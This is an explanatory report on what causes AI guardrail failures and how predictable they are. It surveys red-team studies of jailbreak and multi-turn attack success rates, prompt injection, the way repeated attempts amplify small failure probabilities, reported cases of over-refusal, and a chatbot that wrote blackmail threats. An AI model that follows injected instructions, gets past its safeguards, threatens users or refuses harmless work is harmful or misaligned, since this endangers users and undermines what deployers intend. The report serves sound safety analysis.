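# Causes and predictability of guardrail failures in deployed AI systems

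## What are guardrails, and what counts as a failure?

Guardrails are the measures companies use to keep an artificial intelligence (AI) system from producing harmful text or taking harmful actions. Some are behaviours that a model learns in training. Others are added when the model is used, such as standing instructions, filters and limits on what the system can access. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually have several guardrails at once, because every known guardrail fails some of the time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on over 100 experts, calls these measures safeguards and concludes that they do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in every setting.

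*AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, by Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, uses the word more narrowly, to mean only the filters around a model. The broad sense works better for a question about causes, because some other obstacle may still stop a harm that a filter misses, and it matters whether one was there.

### How a language model writes an answer

A language model writes text one small piece, called a token, at a time. A token can be a single character or a whole word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. GovTech Singapore's *Tokens* splits "She loves ice-cream" into five tokens: "She", "loves", "ice", "-" and "cream".

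During training, the model learns from a very large amount of text which tokens tend to follow which. In use, it takes all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. A 300-word reply takes roughly 400 of these steps. Some models first write reasoning that, as OpenAI explains, does not appear in the answer, and this reasoning also consists of tokens.

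For each new token, the model uses a mechanism called attention to compute how strongly each earlier token should count, since some of the earlier text matters a great deal and most of it hardly matters. Suppose a customer mentions in a first message that a phone belongs to someone else, then asks ten messages later where "it" is now. Attention allows the first message to still affect the reply. Most leading models use the transformer, a design built around attention.

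Chance enters when the software picks the token, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The model gives each candidate token a raw score, z, and the scores become probabilities by the rule

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all the candidates. A small T stretches the gaps between scores and a large T shrinks them. *Temperature*, an entry in an online glossary, has the example "The cat sat on the ___". At a temperature of 0.8, "mat" gets 52%, "floor" 25% and "chair" 2%. Working the rule from those figures, a temperature of 0.2 would lift "mat" to about 95% and push "chair" down to a few in a million, while 1.6 would cut "mat" to about a third and raise "chair" to between 6 and 7%.

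Even at a temperature of 0.2, the model could still choose "chair". Similarly, training can make an unwelcome continuation of a dangerous request very improbable without making it impossible. A deployer cannot simply turn off this randomness either. Real Python, a site for programmers, warns that results are not fully repeatable even at a temperature of zero, and adds that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, rejects any setting but 1.0 on its newer models.

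A model is also only one part of a product. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. A simple chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent can also use tools, such as a browser, a file system or a payment service. The model writes out which tool to use and how, the surrounding software carries out the instruction and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. People have fewer chances to step in before an agent acts.

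### One request, four guardrails

In a hypothetical case, a telephone company runs a support assistant on a model it rents from an AI firm. The AI firm is the developer because it trained the model, and the telephone company is the deployer because it put the model into a product. One firm can be both. A customer writes that his ex-girlfriend is still on his family plan and asks to see where her phone has been this week.

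A guard model, a separate model that reads text and decides whether to block it, may check the message first. *SEALGuard* (2025) lists LlamaGuard and OpenAI's Moderation tool among these outer layers, which can be added without changing the main model. Facebook's owner, Meta, uses a set of these layers called LlamaFirewall in its live products, according to *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026). It has separate components to detect jailbreaks (inputs users write to get past a model's guardrails), inspect agents' reasoning, and catch insecure code. If the telephone company's guard model labels the request as stalking, the customer gets a stock refusal and the main model never receives his message. A guard model can also check the reply before the customer sees it, though each check uses extra computing power.

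Suppose the message gets through. The software has placed a system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions, before the conversation. In this case, it might restrict the assistant to discussing bills and the customer's own handset. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reproduces a more general system prompt, the default safety preamble for Meta's Llama models. In about 80 tokens, it instructs the model to give helpful, respectful and honest answers, to avoid harmful and illegal content, and not to give false information when it lacks an answer. A deployer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but the prompt stops a request only if the model follows it.

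Whether a model refuses a harmful request depends largely on its training. Safety training is the part that teaches it to refuse or redirect such requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Anthropic describes it, people rank two or more sample texts, and the training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In adversarial training, developers build inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to handle them properly. If safety training has worked, the opening words of a refusal are by far the most likely continuation of a request to track a former partner. Of the four kinds of guardrail, only safety training changes the model itself.

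If it has not worked and the model writes a command to the company's location service, limits on permissions can still stop the command. The command has no effect if the assistant lacks access to that service, and even if it has access, the service can require the consent of the person who carries the phone. Red Hat, a software company, recommends giving a model as few powers as it needs, asking for confirmation before risky actions, and having each tool check authorisation for itself, so that "the model is never the authority". *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* distinguishes filtering content from governing what a system may execute, and treats the two as complementary. Such limits can also block legitimate requests, since an assistant without access to the location service cannot help a customer who has left his own phone in a taxi.

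### What counts as a failure

A guardrail failure is a harmful output or action that the guardrails were meant to stop but did not. Only the final result counts. If the assistant tries to look up the ex-girlfriend's phone and the location service rejects the command, no failure has occurred, because a second guardrail held after the first lapsed. Engineers would still want to know about the lapse, much as airlines want to know about near misses.

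The words "were there to stop" refer to somebody's intention, which is not always easy to identify. Burt and colleagues point out that a system can discriminate against a protected group, or give plausible but wrong financial guidance, without using a single banned word. In that case, a word filter has worked as designed. It still makes sense to call the discriminatory answer a guardrail failure if the developer's safety training or the deployer's system prompt was supposed to rule out discrimination. If nobody had thought of the harm, the product had a gap in its guardrails rather than a guardrail failure.

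Two other faults are easy to confuse with this one. One is a wrong refusal, in which the guardrails block something harmless, as when the assistant declines to help the man find his own phone. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a blog post based largely on user complaints, describes an August update after which Google's Gemini app reportedly treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The post also cites a tester's report that the same filters were still letting explicit images through. The evidence is thin, but if the report is right, a product can have too many refusals and too many failures at the same time, so a rise in refusals does not prove that it is safe.

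The other fault is factual error. The research company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four major chatbots, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Some of these errors may do harm, but few of the answers would be guardrail failures. A wrong polling date, for example, is ordinarily only a factual error. The categories can overlap, as when a chatbot invents a drug dose after its deployer told it never to give doses.

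Failures also differ in whether anyone was trying to cause them. In spring 2026, staff of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that all four produced feasible information, each in under 12 hours. Guardrails reacted in every case, with refusals, deletions or suspended accounts, but the testers got around them. A determined person can evidently get past guardrails, but GAO's result cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary users encounter harmful answers.

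Guardrails sometimes fail during ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues describe an early version of a leading chatbot that sometimes wrote threats; one user reported a message about blackmailing, hacking and exposing them. Failures can also be much less obvious. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) counts a system's failure to discourage a user's interest in self-harm as inadvertent harm. Prompt injection blurs the distinction between ordinary use and attacks, because an outsider hides instructions in a web page or document and the model follows them while working for a user who has done nothing unusual. It still belongs with the attacks, because the outsider intended to make the system fail.

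### Where a failure might come from

The three possible causes of a guardrail failure are the model's architecture, its training, and its deployment context. The deployment context is everything around the model in use, including the system prompt, conversation history, tools, permissions and users.

The case that architecture causes guardrail failures starts with the fact that the telephone company's instructions, the customer's message and any document he attaches all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Even the markers that show who is speaking and where a message ends are tokens, as OpenAI explains to programmers. The model therefore has to learn to treat the deployer's instructions differently from a stranger's text. GAO traces misuse to this kind of weakness, writing that generative AI cannot easily tell harmless requests from malicious instructions. *Formula Predicts When AI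 Chatbots Are at Risk of Turning Bad* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers at George Washington University have published a mathematical model of when a transformer starts behaving badly partway through a conversation.

Some failures come from training. For example, Bengio and colleagues review several studies that found chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data. The transformer is the same in every language, so the difference probably comes from the training data.

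As an example of deployment context, the same review cites an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. Without access to that tool, the model could not have leaked the image that way. Most real failures probably involve more than one of the three, and separating them requires a test that varies one while holding the others constant.

### The case, the rate and the kind

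People often call guardrail failures unpredictable, and they can mean at least three things by it. They may mean that nobody can predict a particular failure, how many failures there will be, or what new kinds will appear. With road accidents, for example, nobody can say which driver will crash tomorrow, but a transport ministry can make a decent estimate of next year's total because it covers millions of journeys under conditions that change slowly. Nobody could have predicted from accident records in the 1970s that drivers would crash while reading text messages.

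Predicting the case means saying which response will fail. The George Washington formula is meant to do something like this, since it concerns the point at which a particular conversation goes wrong. Predicting the rate means saying how often failures will occur over many conversations, which is easier when the numbers are large. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot gives 10 million replies a day and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. The expected number of harmful replies is 100 a day. If the replies fail independently of one another, the typical deviation is about the square root of that, or 10, so most days will have between 80 and 120. A forecast that every reply will be harmless would be right 99,999 times in 100,000 but would identify none of the harmful replies.

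That calculation depends on steady conditions, and conditions are less steady for AI products than for roads. Updating a model is close to replacing every driver in a country overnight, so yesterday's rate may no longer apply. Road totals also depend on drivers trying not to crash, whereas attackers try to cause failures and repeat whatever works.

Predicting the kind of failure means saying what new kinds will appear, and past counts help least with that. Bengio and colleagues report that even developers often cannot anticipate the specific ways their models will fail, or show that a given failure will not happen. A developer might still know quite accurately how often its model produces the kinds of failure it already knows about.

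## How often do guardrails fail, and why not every time?

Published failure rates for leading chatbots run from about 2% to almost 90%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between the models, but the testers also used very different methods. Some sent one message and scored one reply, while others kept pressing for hours. To compare the rates, it helps to know what each group of testers counted and what they divided it by.

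### Four covert tests

GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok with two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. Staff chose the scenarios after consulting experts, as GAO explains in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). They randomly assigned each of the four platforms, the most used as of April 2026, to one scenario. They ran the experiment only once per platform and did not disclose which platform produced which result, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

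To see whether the plans would work, GAO staff did research, visited sites and interviewed experts, including the commander of a bomb squad. The plans contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another missed high walls that would have hidden the targets. GAO still judged the information feasible in all four cases. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but the platforms turned it into plans within hours, work that might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

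All four platforms put up some resistance. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) gives a rough count for one of them. The company behind it told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals, and a third got replies that steered towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who directs this kind of audit at GAO, answered that the testers had still obtained what they were after. Both accounts can be true, because the guardrails reacted to about two in three prompts but did not stop the attempt as a whole. The company's three categories leave no room for harmful answers, so some of the replies it counted as harmless may have been harmless only on their own.

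All four chatbots failed their tests, but four tests are too few to establish a failure rate. If each chatbot gave way to only half of such attempts, all four would still fail together one time in 16. The tests can't be used to rank the chatbots either, since each was tested only once and they did not all face the same scenario. Anthropic disputed the comparison between models and said it could not verify the findings. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said their products had improved since. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so a less skilled attacker might have failed or taken much longer.

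### One message or a whole conversation

Estimating failure rates requires many trials. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study from the network equipment company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI in two ways. In the single-turn test, they sent each model 2,006 hostile prompts and scored one reply to each. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could read the reply and adapt the next message. This test included 6,986 attacks across 1,456 conversations.

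The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against ten of the models. The single-turn figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026), and those for Nova Lite and Nova Micro are calculated from the gaps that Conley and Chang report.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
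| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Most models did worse in longer conversations, with GPT-5.4 about nine times worse, but Amazon's three Nova models did much better. Extra turns alone should never make an attack less likely to work, because an attacker who can send more messages can also stop after one. The Nova models probably did better because the two tests used different attacks and these models happened to be weak against the single-turn set. The gap between the columns therefore reflects both the effect of persistence and the difficulty of the particular prompts.

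The two Grok rows make a cleaner comparison because only the reasoning mode differed, and the multi-turn rate halved when it was on. The type of harm also mattered. Across all 15 models, 3.7% of attacks about bomb threats succeeded, compared with 61.3% of those about murder, though these figures come from only 54 and 75 attacks respectively.

For a rate p measured on n independent attempts, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks on average, which would put GPT-5.4's margin at roughly 4 percentage points. But these attacks came from only about 97 conversations per model, and if attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the margin could be as wide as 9 points. Even then, GPT-5.4's rate can be distinguished from Gemini 3 Pro's, but not from GPT-5.2's.

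Conley and Chang tested models without the filters and system prompts that a finished product would have. Cisco also sells protection for AI systems, and its summary uses the finding that no model is safe as a reason to add safeguards outside the model. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), from McGill University, which has no such product to sell, covered consumer apps as well. It reports 420 multi-turn attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, of which 145, or 35%, ended with the system producing the harmful content in full.

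Failure rates varied widely around that average. Gemini's app failed in 67% of runs, Meta AI's in 5%, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, tested through the API that software developers use, in 2%. Each system had 60 runs, so Meta AI failed three times and Claude Haiku once. One failure in 60 is compatible with a true rate of almost 9%, so these results don't show that Claude Haiku is safer than Meta AI. Both are clearly safer than Gemini on these attacks. A spread this wide means that some companies' choices are working much better than others', so the limits of the technology can't fully explain the failures.

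### Users who make no secret of it

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran tests that imitated a troubled user more than a skilled attacker. For the first study, *Fake friend* (2025), researchers opened ChatGPT accounts as three invented 13-year-olds, with themes of mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse. Each account had a list of 20 prompts. Vilcarino (2025) reports 1,200 responses in total, more than half of them harmful.

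The 1,200 responses came from 60 prompts (three lists of 20), or about 20 responses per prompt, so they are better evidence of how ChatGPT handled those prompts than of how it treats teenagers in general. The failure rate also depends on how the responses were scored. Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found, according to the account PBS published, that the chatbot typically gave a warning and then detailed, personalised plans. A tester who gave credit for the warning would have found a lower failure rate.

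The second study, done with CNN, tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios of planned violence, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Gizmodo reports that each conversation included two prompts suggesting that the user had violence in mind and two asking for help, and that the researchers tested each chatbot on each scenario twice. The study's total of 720 responses matches the number of replies to the requests for help (10 chatbots × 18 scenarios × 2 requests × 2 runs). Engadget reports that the chatbots gave usable help about 75% of the time and discouraged the user in only 12% of cases. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses.

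Claude did best, refusing in 68% of cases by Greenberg's account, or about 49 of 72 replies, which leaves 32% without a refusal. In the McGill audit, a Claude model failed in 2% of runs, and in Cisco's multi-turn test, five Claude models failed in 11 to 16%. No single figure is Claude's failure rate, because the tests did not all use the same model versions and they defined failure differently. A reply can fall short of a refusal without giving real help, and the McGill team counted only harmful content in full.

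### Why these rates say little about ordinary use

In every one of these tests, somebody was trying to get something harmful. Most people who open a chatbot want a recipe or help with a spreadsheet. The failure rate over all traffic depends on the mix:

overall rate = Σ (share of conversations of each type) × (failure rate within that type)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one conversation in 10,000 is a serious multi-turn attack and that a quarter of these attacks succeed. Attacks then cause 2.5 failures per 100,000 conversations. If attacks become half as common, that figure also halves, even though the model is just as vulnerable. The attack tests measure how often attacks succeed, not how often they occur, and Conley and Chang warn that their results do not estimate real-world prevalence. OpenAI, by contrast, counts the misbehaviours it tracks in ordinary traffic, and reports them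 per 100,000 conversations because percentages would be awkwardly small.

Rare failures hardly ever turn up in a small sample of ordinary conversations. If one conversation in 100,000 goes wrong, a random sample of 2,006, the size of Cisco's single-turn set, has a 98% chance of containing no failures. When a sample of n conversations contains no failures, a standard rule of thumb puts the true rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show that failures are rarer than one in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 conversations without one. Testers can find out that a weakness exists with much less testing if they use hostile prompts, but those prompts don't measure how often users will run into it.

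### Why the same request gets different answers

A chatbot can refuse a harmful request and then answer the same request, word for word, in a new conversation, even though the model has not changed. The main reason is the random choice of tokens.

In a simplified case, the reply to a harmful request opens with either a refusal (97% probability) or the start of an answer (3%). The software draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the reply opens with the refusal if the number is below 0.97 and with the answer if it is above. The opening strongly influences the rest of the reply. The 3% is this request's elicitation probability, the chance that asking a given query once produces a given harmful behaviour.

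Computers usually calculate such random numbers from a starting number called a seed. The same seed gives the same sequence of numbers, so a tester who fixes the seed and everything else should get the same reply twice. A public chatbot normally uses a new seed for each reply, so the same prompt can get different replies.

Lowering the temperature makes a model more consistent, but not necessarily safer. In the two-way example, dividing the scores by the temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 0.5 squares them. If the odds of an answer are 3 to 97, its chance drops from 3% to about 0.1%. But if the chance starts at 60%, it rises to 69%. A chance of exactly 50% stays the same at any temperature above zero.

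Replies can differ between runs even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the token with the highest score (greedy decoding) instead of drawing one at random. The likely cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, in a format called floating point, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if 1,000 + 4 + 4 is rounded to three significant digits after every step, adding from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 both times. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

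The graphics processors that run language models split long sums among many units working in parallel, and the order of addition can depend on what else the processor is handling. The resulting differences are tiny. They matter only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied, because they can then change which token the model picks, and the model continues from a different text.

### How often the verdict changes

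*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measures how much refusals vary with random seed and temperature. Larsen tested four small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Each model answered 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, without jailbreaks, under 20 settings (five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1), for a total of 70,080 replies. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer.

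The label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. A single odd label among the 20 replies was enough to count as a change. Larsen also uses a stricter measure, the Safety Stability Index, which is the share of the 20 replies that have the most common label. If a request counts as unstable only when fewer than 16 of the 20 agree, the range falls to 7 to 12%. Many of the changes were between refusals and partial answers. When those two labels are merged, the average share of requests that changed label drops from 24.9% to 11.4%. These requests got a full answer in some replies and a refusal or partial answer in others.

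Instability varied widely by topic. It was by far the most common in requests for copyrighted text, affecting 89% of 112, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Requests with blunt words such as "bomb" tended to get more consistent responses. Larsen interprets this as a sign that models are inconsistent when it is unclear whether something counts as harm. That seems right, and it makes the headline figure a little less alarming. It also means that instability is partly predictable. In an exploratory analysis, a simple statistical model that used only surface features, such as word length and the number of sensitive terms, ranked an unstable request above a stable one 73% of the time. This suggests that someone could often predict which requests will get mixed responses, even if they couldn't predict the result of any particular try.

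As expected, labels were more consistent at a lower temperature. When only the seed changed, 13 to 24% of requests changed label at a temperature of 1, and 5 to 12% still did at zero. Some of the changes at zero come from the models, whose replies still varied. At that temperature, Llama gave identical replies under all five seeds for 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 for only 18%.

Some of the changes at temperature zero come from the judge. Larsen left the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, at its default temperature of 1, so its verdicts also involved chance. Even when all five replies to a request were identical, the judge gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 requests with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes therefore came from the judge alone. If the judge was as erratic on the rest of the replies, it could account for around 51 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes, but only one or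 two of Llama's roughly 45. So Llama's changes look real, but many of Qwen 2.5's may not be. Larsen could not run this check on the other two models.

The choice of judge also affected the main result. For Llama's replies, a second judge model detected changes in 32% of requests, compared with 27% for Claude. When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the figure for Llama and Qwen 2.5 together fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The remaining instability is hard to attribute to the scoring.

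Larsen recommends low temperatures where safety matters, but full answers to harmful requests were rarest, at 3.0%, at the highest temperature, which weakens the case. Larsen suspects that some replies at that temperature were too garbled to be useful. Not every model has an adjustable temperature, and a model can fail even with no randomness if the harmful answer is its most likely output.

Larsen leaves open whether the largest commercial models are as inconsistent. The McGill audit is weak evidence that they may be. In one set of attempts to get self-harm material, guardrails failed two out of six times on Gemini's app and two out of six times on the developer version of ChatGPT. But the audit varied its approach and used both English and French, so chance is only one possible explanation for the mixed results.

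Testing a model is more reliable with several replies per request than with one. With Llama, the verdict on a single reply matched the majority verdict on all 20 replies for 92.5% of requests. Using three replies raised that to about 95%, and using ten raised it to about 98%. A benchmark with one reply per request may get the overall rate about right, because errors in both directions partly cancel, but it will mislabel a fair number of individual requests.

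### What repetition does to a small risk

An attacker can also ask more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A 99% refusal rate is not much of an obstacle to an attacker who can automate attempts. With p at 1%, the chance of at least one failure is 9.6% over ten attempts and 63% over 100. It reaches 50% at 69 attempts and 95% at 299. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to 9.5%, but over 1,000 attempts it is 63% again.

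In this formula, p must be the chance of failure for the particular request being repeated, but published rates are averages over many requests. If a model always answers one request in 100 and never answers the other 99, it fails on 1% of all attempts, but repeating a randomly chosen request 100 times succeeds only 1% of the time, rather than the 63% the formula gives. If half of the requests have a 2% chance and the other half have none, the average is again 1%, and 100 attempts succeed 43% of the time. Whenever the risk varies between requests, using the average rate overstates how often repetition succeeds on a randomly chosen request.

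This effect can be large, as in Larsen's data. Even at the temperature where full answers were rarest, the models gave them 3% of the time. If every request had carried a 3% chance, about 46% would have produced a full answer at least once in 20 tries, but only 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model (13%) did. For those 454, Larsen calculates that an attacker would typically need only two tries to get a full answer, and that 69% would produce one within five. Some of these were requests the models answered most of the time, so the figures do not mean that a model that usually refuses a request will typically answer it on the second try.

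A second guardrail lowers p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, if it does not fail on the same things as the first. If a filter catches 90% of the harmful answers that get past the model, independently each time, p falls from 1% to 0.1%. But if the filter always misses one kind of answer, it gives no protection against an attacker who keeps asking for that kind. Repeated attempts are easier to detect, though, because 100 attempts from one account are more noticeable than one.

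## How much does the architecture explain?

Most leading chatbots are transformers, so a flaw in that design would affect nearly all of them, regardless of who trained them or which product they are used in. There are three arguments that such a flaw exists. The first is based on how text enters the model, the second on the arithmetic of attention, and the third on mathematical proofs that training and filters cannot be perfect, though these proofs depend very little on the transformer itself.

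### One stream for commands and quotations

Suppose a customer asks the telephone company's assistant to summarise an attached letter, not noticing that it contains a line telling the assistant to change the contact address on the account. The model receives the system prompt, the customer's request and the letter as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in how it processes that sequence marks the letter as text whose instructions it must not follow. If the assistant changes the address, the prompt injection has worked.

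Programmers have dealt with a similar problem in SQL, a language for querying databases. Many websites used to build SQL commands by pasting a visitor's text into a template. A visitor who typed a piece of SQL could change what the command did, an attack known as SQL injection. The usual fix is to send the template and the text to the database separately. The database processes the template before it adds the text, so the text cannot become part of the command.

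The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL injection. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes language models as "inherently confusable" and treats prompt injection as a risk that no product can fully remove. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's explanation that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions because "there is only ever 'next token'".

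Developers try to restore the distinction between instructions and data by training models to recognize it or by scanning for hidden commands. The Record reports the NCSC's objection that all such methods lay the distinction over a technology that inherently lacks it. The objection is true but easy to overstate, because the markers that show who is speaking give the model information about where each piece of text came from, and a deployer can stop outsiders from entering those markers. But the model is not forced to act on that information, so the separation depends on how well the model was trained to do so.

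A modified architecture might help a model keep data apart from instructions, but it would not guarantee it. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) changed several models so that the internal representation of every data token carries a distinctive mark. The models became better at separating the two, but they still had to learn what the mark meant. Complete separation would also make models less useful, since people often want a model to act on what it reads. For example, a customer might reasonably ask the assistant to follow the steps in a letter the company sent.

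The large developers broadly share the NCSC's pessimism about a complete fix. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and said it would probably never be fully solved. Anthropic reported in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025) that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser succeeded about 1% of the time with new safeguards, and still called that a meaningful risk.

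Low figures of this kind can also depend on how hard the testers tried. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025). In the originally reported tests, almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

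If developers cannot make the model reliable, they can still limit the damage when someone fools it. The NCSC considers a language model a confusable deputy, a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its powers. It advises developers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* also reports the agency's view that a language model may be the wrong technology for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

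Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues (2025) built a system along these lines, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model reads the untrusted material, but it has no tools and can only return pieces of information. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against fixed rules before taking any action. If the customer asks only for a summary, the program contains no step that changes an address, and nothing in the letter can add one.

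CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of agents, compared with 84% for a system without the protection. Hidden text can still distort the summary, because the second model reads the letter in the ordinary way. Somebody also has to write a rule to cover any action whose details come from the letter.

The NCSC moved further in this direction in August 2026 with interim guidance on agents. According to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), the NCSC tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, and not to rely on the model's built-in safety features. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) lists sandboxing (running the agent in a closed environment), human oversight and tight access controls among the measures. These controls all operate outside the model. A model can mistake a quotation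 for a command because it receives both in a single stream of tokens, but the resulting harm depends mostly on what the deployer has connected to the model.

### How a good answer could tip into a bad one

Prompt injection requires an outsider, but Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, the physicists behind the George Washington formula, argue that attention can push a model into undesirable output even after an innocent prompt. They first derived the formula for one attention head, the basic unit that computes attention, in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025). A real model has many heads in each of many layers. In *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (2026), they treat the whole stack as if it behaved like a single effective head.

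A model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The dot product of two vectors comes from multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, so (1, 2)·(3, 4) = 1×3 + 2×4 = 11. It is large when the vectors point in similar directions, and also when they are long.

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, work with three vectors. B stands for desirable output. For a question about the shape of the Earth, they get B by running six phrases such as "The Earth is round" through the model and averaging the vectors in its second-to-last layer. D stands for undesirable output and comes from six phrases such as "The Earth is flat". C is the average over the conversation so far. The quantity that matters is

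x = C·(D−B)

which is the same as C·D − C·B. If x is positive, the conversation matches the undesirable phrases better than the desirable ones, and the theory predicts undesirable output next. If x is negative, it predicts desirable output.

An answer can start well and then change because everything the model writes becomes part of the conversation. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), an article on legal liability, sets out the arithmetic for one head. The attention paid to an earlier token i is

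a_i = exp(s_i / T_eff) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T_eff)

Here s_i is the dot product of the current token's vector and the earlier token's vector, and T_eff controls how strongly attention concentrates on the best matches. T_eff is separate from the temperature setting that a deployer can change. The attention weights add up to one, so each new phrase takes some attention away from the user's prompt.

Suppose the model begins with desirable phrases. The conversation then looks more and more like B. This would normally keep the answer on track, but B might have a larger dot product with D than with itself. In that case, each desirable phrase raises the score for D by more than it raises the score for B, and D eventually overtakes. The number of desirable outputs before that happens is approximately

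n* = [C·(D−B)] / [B·(B−D)] × exp(B·(C−B))

rounded up to a whole number, with C taken at the start of the reply. There are three cases:

- If x is positive, the output is undesirable from the start, so n* = 0.
- If x is negative and B·D is greater than B·B, the answer starts well and tips after n* outputs.
- If x is negative and B·D is less than B·B, the answer stays desirable and n* is infinite.

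Suppose B = (1, 0), D = (1.5, −1) and C = (1, 2), and only B and D compete. Then D−B = (0.5, −1), so x = 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and the answer starts well. B·(B−D) is −0.5. The exponential equals 1 because the dot product of C−B = (0, 2) with B is zero. So n* = (−1.5)/(−0.5) × 1 = 3.

Following the attention head step by step gives the same result. With these numbers, the head gives equal attention to the prompt and each desirable output, so it takes a plain average.

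| Desirable outputs so far | Average of the conversation | Score for B | Score for D | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 1 | −0.5 | B |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | B |
| 2 | (1, 0.67) | 1 | 0.83 | B |
| 3 | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | D |

After three outputs the scores are tied, which Johnson and Huo count as undesirable. The change then reinforces itself. Once the conversation contains one D, the next scores are 2.60 for D and 1.32 for B.

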